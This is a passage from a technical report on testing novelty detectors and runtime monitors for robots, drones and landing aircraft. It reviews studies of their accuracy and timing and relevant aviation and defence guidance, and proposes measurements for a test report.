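In their demonstration, Yuhas and Easwaran ran the lane follower, an optical-flow novelty detector and the compact object detector YOLOv7-tiny at the same time on a Duckiebot's 2 GB Jetson Nano. They used falling confetti to simulate snow. The novelty detector stopped the robot in the confetti and raised no false alarm when the track was clear.

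A novelty detector of this design took about 53 ms on average when it ran alone. With all three tasks running, the researchers could say only that it responded in under 800 ms, a limit about 15 times that average. The computer ran a real-time version of Linux, which evidently isn't enough to keep response times short when the processor is overloaded.

The object detector slowed down the most. It took 163 ms when run alone and far longer when run alongside other software, probably because the processor was almost fully occupied and the memory had run out. The delay was harmless in the demonstration because the bounding boxes were only displayed, but a drone that steers by its object detector would lose track of its target's position.

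Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, therefore chose the settings of both networks together. They combined errors and missed deadlines in one measure of risk for a simulated car:

risk = 3 × P(hazard but no braking) + 1 × P(braking but no hazard)

The weights reflect a judgement that hitting something is worse than being hit from behind. If either network misses its deadline, the software discards its work. When the object detector overlooks a hazard or runs late, the car still brakes if the novelty detector raises a flag in time, whereas a car without a novelty detector would not.

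They timed the networks on a 2 GB Jetson Nano, where the two had to take turns on the GPU:

| System | Deadline | Object detector's image size | Lowest risk | Average GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector only | 250 ms | 192 × 192 | 0.634 | 93% |
| Both networks | 333 ms | 384 × 384 | 0.274 | 66% |
| Both networks | 250 ms | 160 × 160 | 0.210 | 92% |
| Both networks | 200 ms | no workable design | – | – |

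At the 250 ms deadline, adding the novelty detector cut the risk by two-thirds. The paper reports the reduction as 42.3%, which is the difference between the two risk values in percentage points. To fit both networks within the deadline, the search chose smaller input images for the object detector. It also rejected VAEs that reconstruct the image, because they missed too many deadlines. Allowing more time did not lower the risk further, because the remaining risk came from the networks' own errors.

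The benefit depends on how common novel images are. Eight of the ten rain levels in the simulated data counted as novel, so if the test images had the same mix, heavy rain was far more common than on most roads. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge the risk figure is valid only if the data matches real use. They also treated successive frames as independent, although a car that fails in one rainy frame will often fail in the next. A munitions developer would need different weights, because the harm from striking the wrong object differs from the harm from an unnecessary abort.

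### Monitors for landing aircraft

Aviation researchers have tested monitors on a larger aircraft, but with much less attention to timing. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes work at the German Aerospace Center on a camera that checks an air taxi's landing site for people. The researchers flew a six-rotor drone 12 times, with YOLOv7-tiny running on a Jetson AGX Orin. The site was empty on the first flight, and mannequins stood in for people on the other 11.

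One monitor checked whether the drone was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers had built the person detector. These were a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, a camera tilt of up to 10° and a permitted area. A second monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. If either monitor raised an alert, the software marked the detections as untrustworthy.

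The researchers labelled 587 of the recorded images by hand. Across all flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its boxes were correct. In the conditions that the monitor accepted, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its boxes were correct. Simple limits on height, speed and camera angle account for this improvement and need almost no computing.

The image monitor was tested with three layers of clear tape over the lens. The blurred images had an edge value of at most 0.01, while the other images had at least 0.1. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor without the edge measurement would probably have missed the fault.

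The person detector ran at up to 15 frames a second, which Torens and colleagues consider ample for an aircraft that can hover for a few seconds before landing. They give no running time for the monitors. The edge filter takes about 11 million multiplications per image, far fewer than the network, but this count doesn't show how long the filter could be delayed on a busy computer. The warnings went to an operator on the ground, not to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether a warning would arrive in time to stop a landing.

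The runway study by Dario and colleagues, which used similar checks, offers a common way to compare monitors. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the result. Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts it. Availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects it anyway. On 2,212 synthetic landing images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time:

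| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Logits | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column follows from the others. If a monitor rejected images at random, 20% of its rejections would be justified, so the first two checks barely beat chance on this set, and only the logit check clearly did better.

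The image statistics were far more sensitive to damaged images. With mild noise added, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images. The monitor caught all of those errors, but it also rejected nearly every image the network got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system.

They did not measure response times either, although they cite earlier work that describes their type of logit monitor as fast. Their first two checks run before the network, so any time these checks take delays every frame that passes them. A tester could include timing in the three measures by counting a flag that arrived too late as residual hazard.

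### What official guidance asks for

European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring a novelty detector. Torens and colleagues quote 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that developers should design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified range and distribution, and should write requirements for detecting out-of-distribution data. Under the same guidance, users should receive information about unsafe conditions in time to act. None of the quoted objectives limits the monitor's response time, memory use, power use or effect on the network it checks.

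The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 covers runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex function and switches to a simpler backup if necessary. According to Torens and colleagues, the standard leaves the developer to decide when and how to switch.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also includes a diagram of a runtime assurance architecture. It cautions that frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any one test, which applies to a drone that receives retrained networks. Slides about the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, recommend runtime monitoring and suggest RV-Monitor and Java-MOP as tools. These check a program's behaviour against written rules, so they could enforce a height limit but could not recognise an unfamiliar tank.

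DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists runtime assurance, adversarial testing and continuous testing among its test methods. A manual from DoD (2024) sets out procedures and responsibilities for the later operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A tester who uses runtime assurance still needs a limit on how late a flag can be, which depends on the platform's speed and how quickly it can turn away.

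The UK's main directive is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the UK's defence science laboratory. Outsiders therefore can't establish everything the UK asks of an on-board monitor.

### What a test report would need

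Four measurements would cover the gaps in these studies:

| Measurement | Test conditions | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the deployed threshold | The compressed network that will fly, with its threshold reset | Novel objects missed and false alarms per minute |
| Response time | All other tasks running, at the highest permitted temperature | Longest time observed and share of results past the deadline |
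| Effect on the recognition network | The same load, with the novelty detector on and then off | Changes in its response time, dropped frames and accuracy |
| Flags in time to act | Approaches to novel objects at operating speed | Share of objects flagged while the platform could still turn away |

The accuracy test should include look-alike vehicles and bad weather, as it should for any compressed network. It should also include long recordings with nothing novel in them, to measure how often the platform would abort for no reason.

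A response-time test of 1,000 frames at 30 frames a second lasts 33 seconds, which is probably too short for the computer to heat up. The test should include the most crowded scenes, because an object detector needs more computation when it finds more boxes, as does a novelty detector that scores each box.

Comparing runs with the novelty detector off and on separates its effect on the recognition network from the effects of the other tasks. If the recognition network has to run slower or use smaller images to make room for the detector, the report should include any targets the network misses as a result.

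The last measurement combines accuracy and timing by counting only the flags that come early enough for the drone to act. Suppose a drone approaches 100 unfamiliar vehicles, and the detector flags 80 of them. If the drone needs 22 m to turn away, as in the earlier example, and only 68 of the flags come while it still has that distance left, the useful detection rate is 68%. Engineers can test this safely by playing recorded video through the real computer at full speed, but they should also run some flights in which the flag controls the steering, so that the measurement includes the time the aircraft takes to respond.

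The number of trials limits how reliable a developer can claim the detector is. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of flags arrive in time, a developer needs 59 independent approaches without a late flag. Showing with the same confidence that at least 99% arrive in time takes 299 approaches, again all on time. Repeated passes over the same vehicle in the same light would provide much less evidence because they are not independent.
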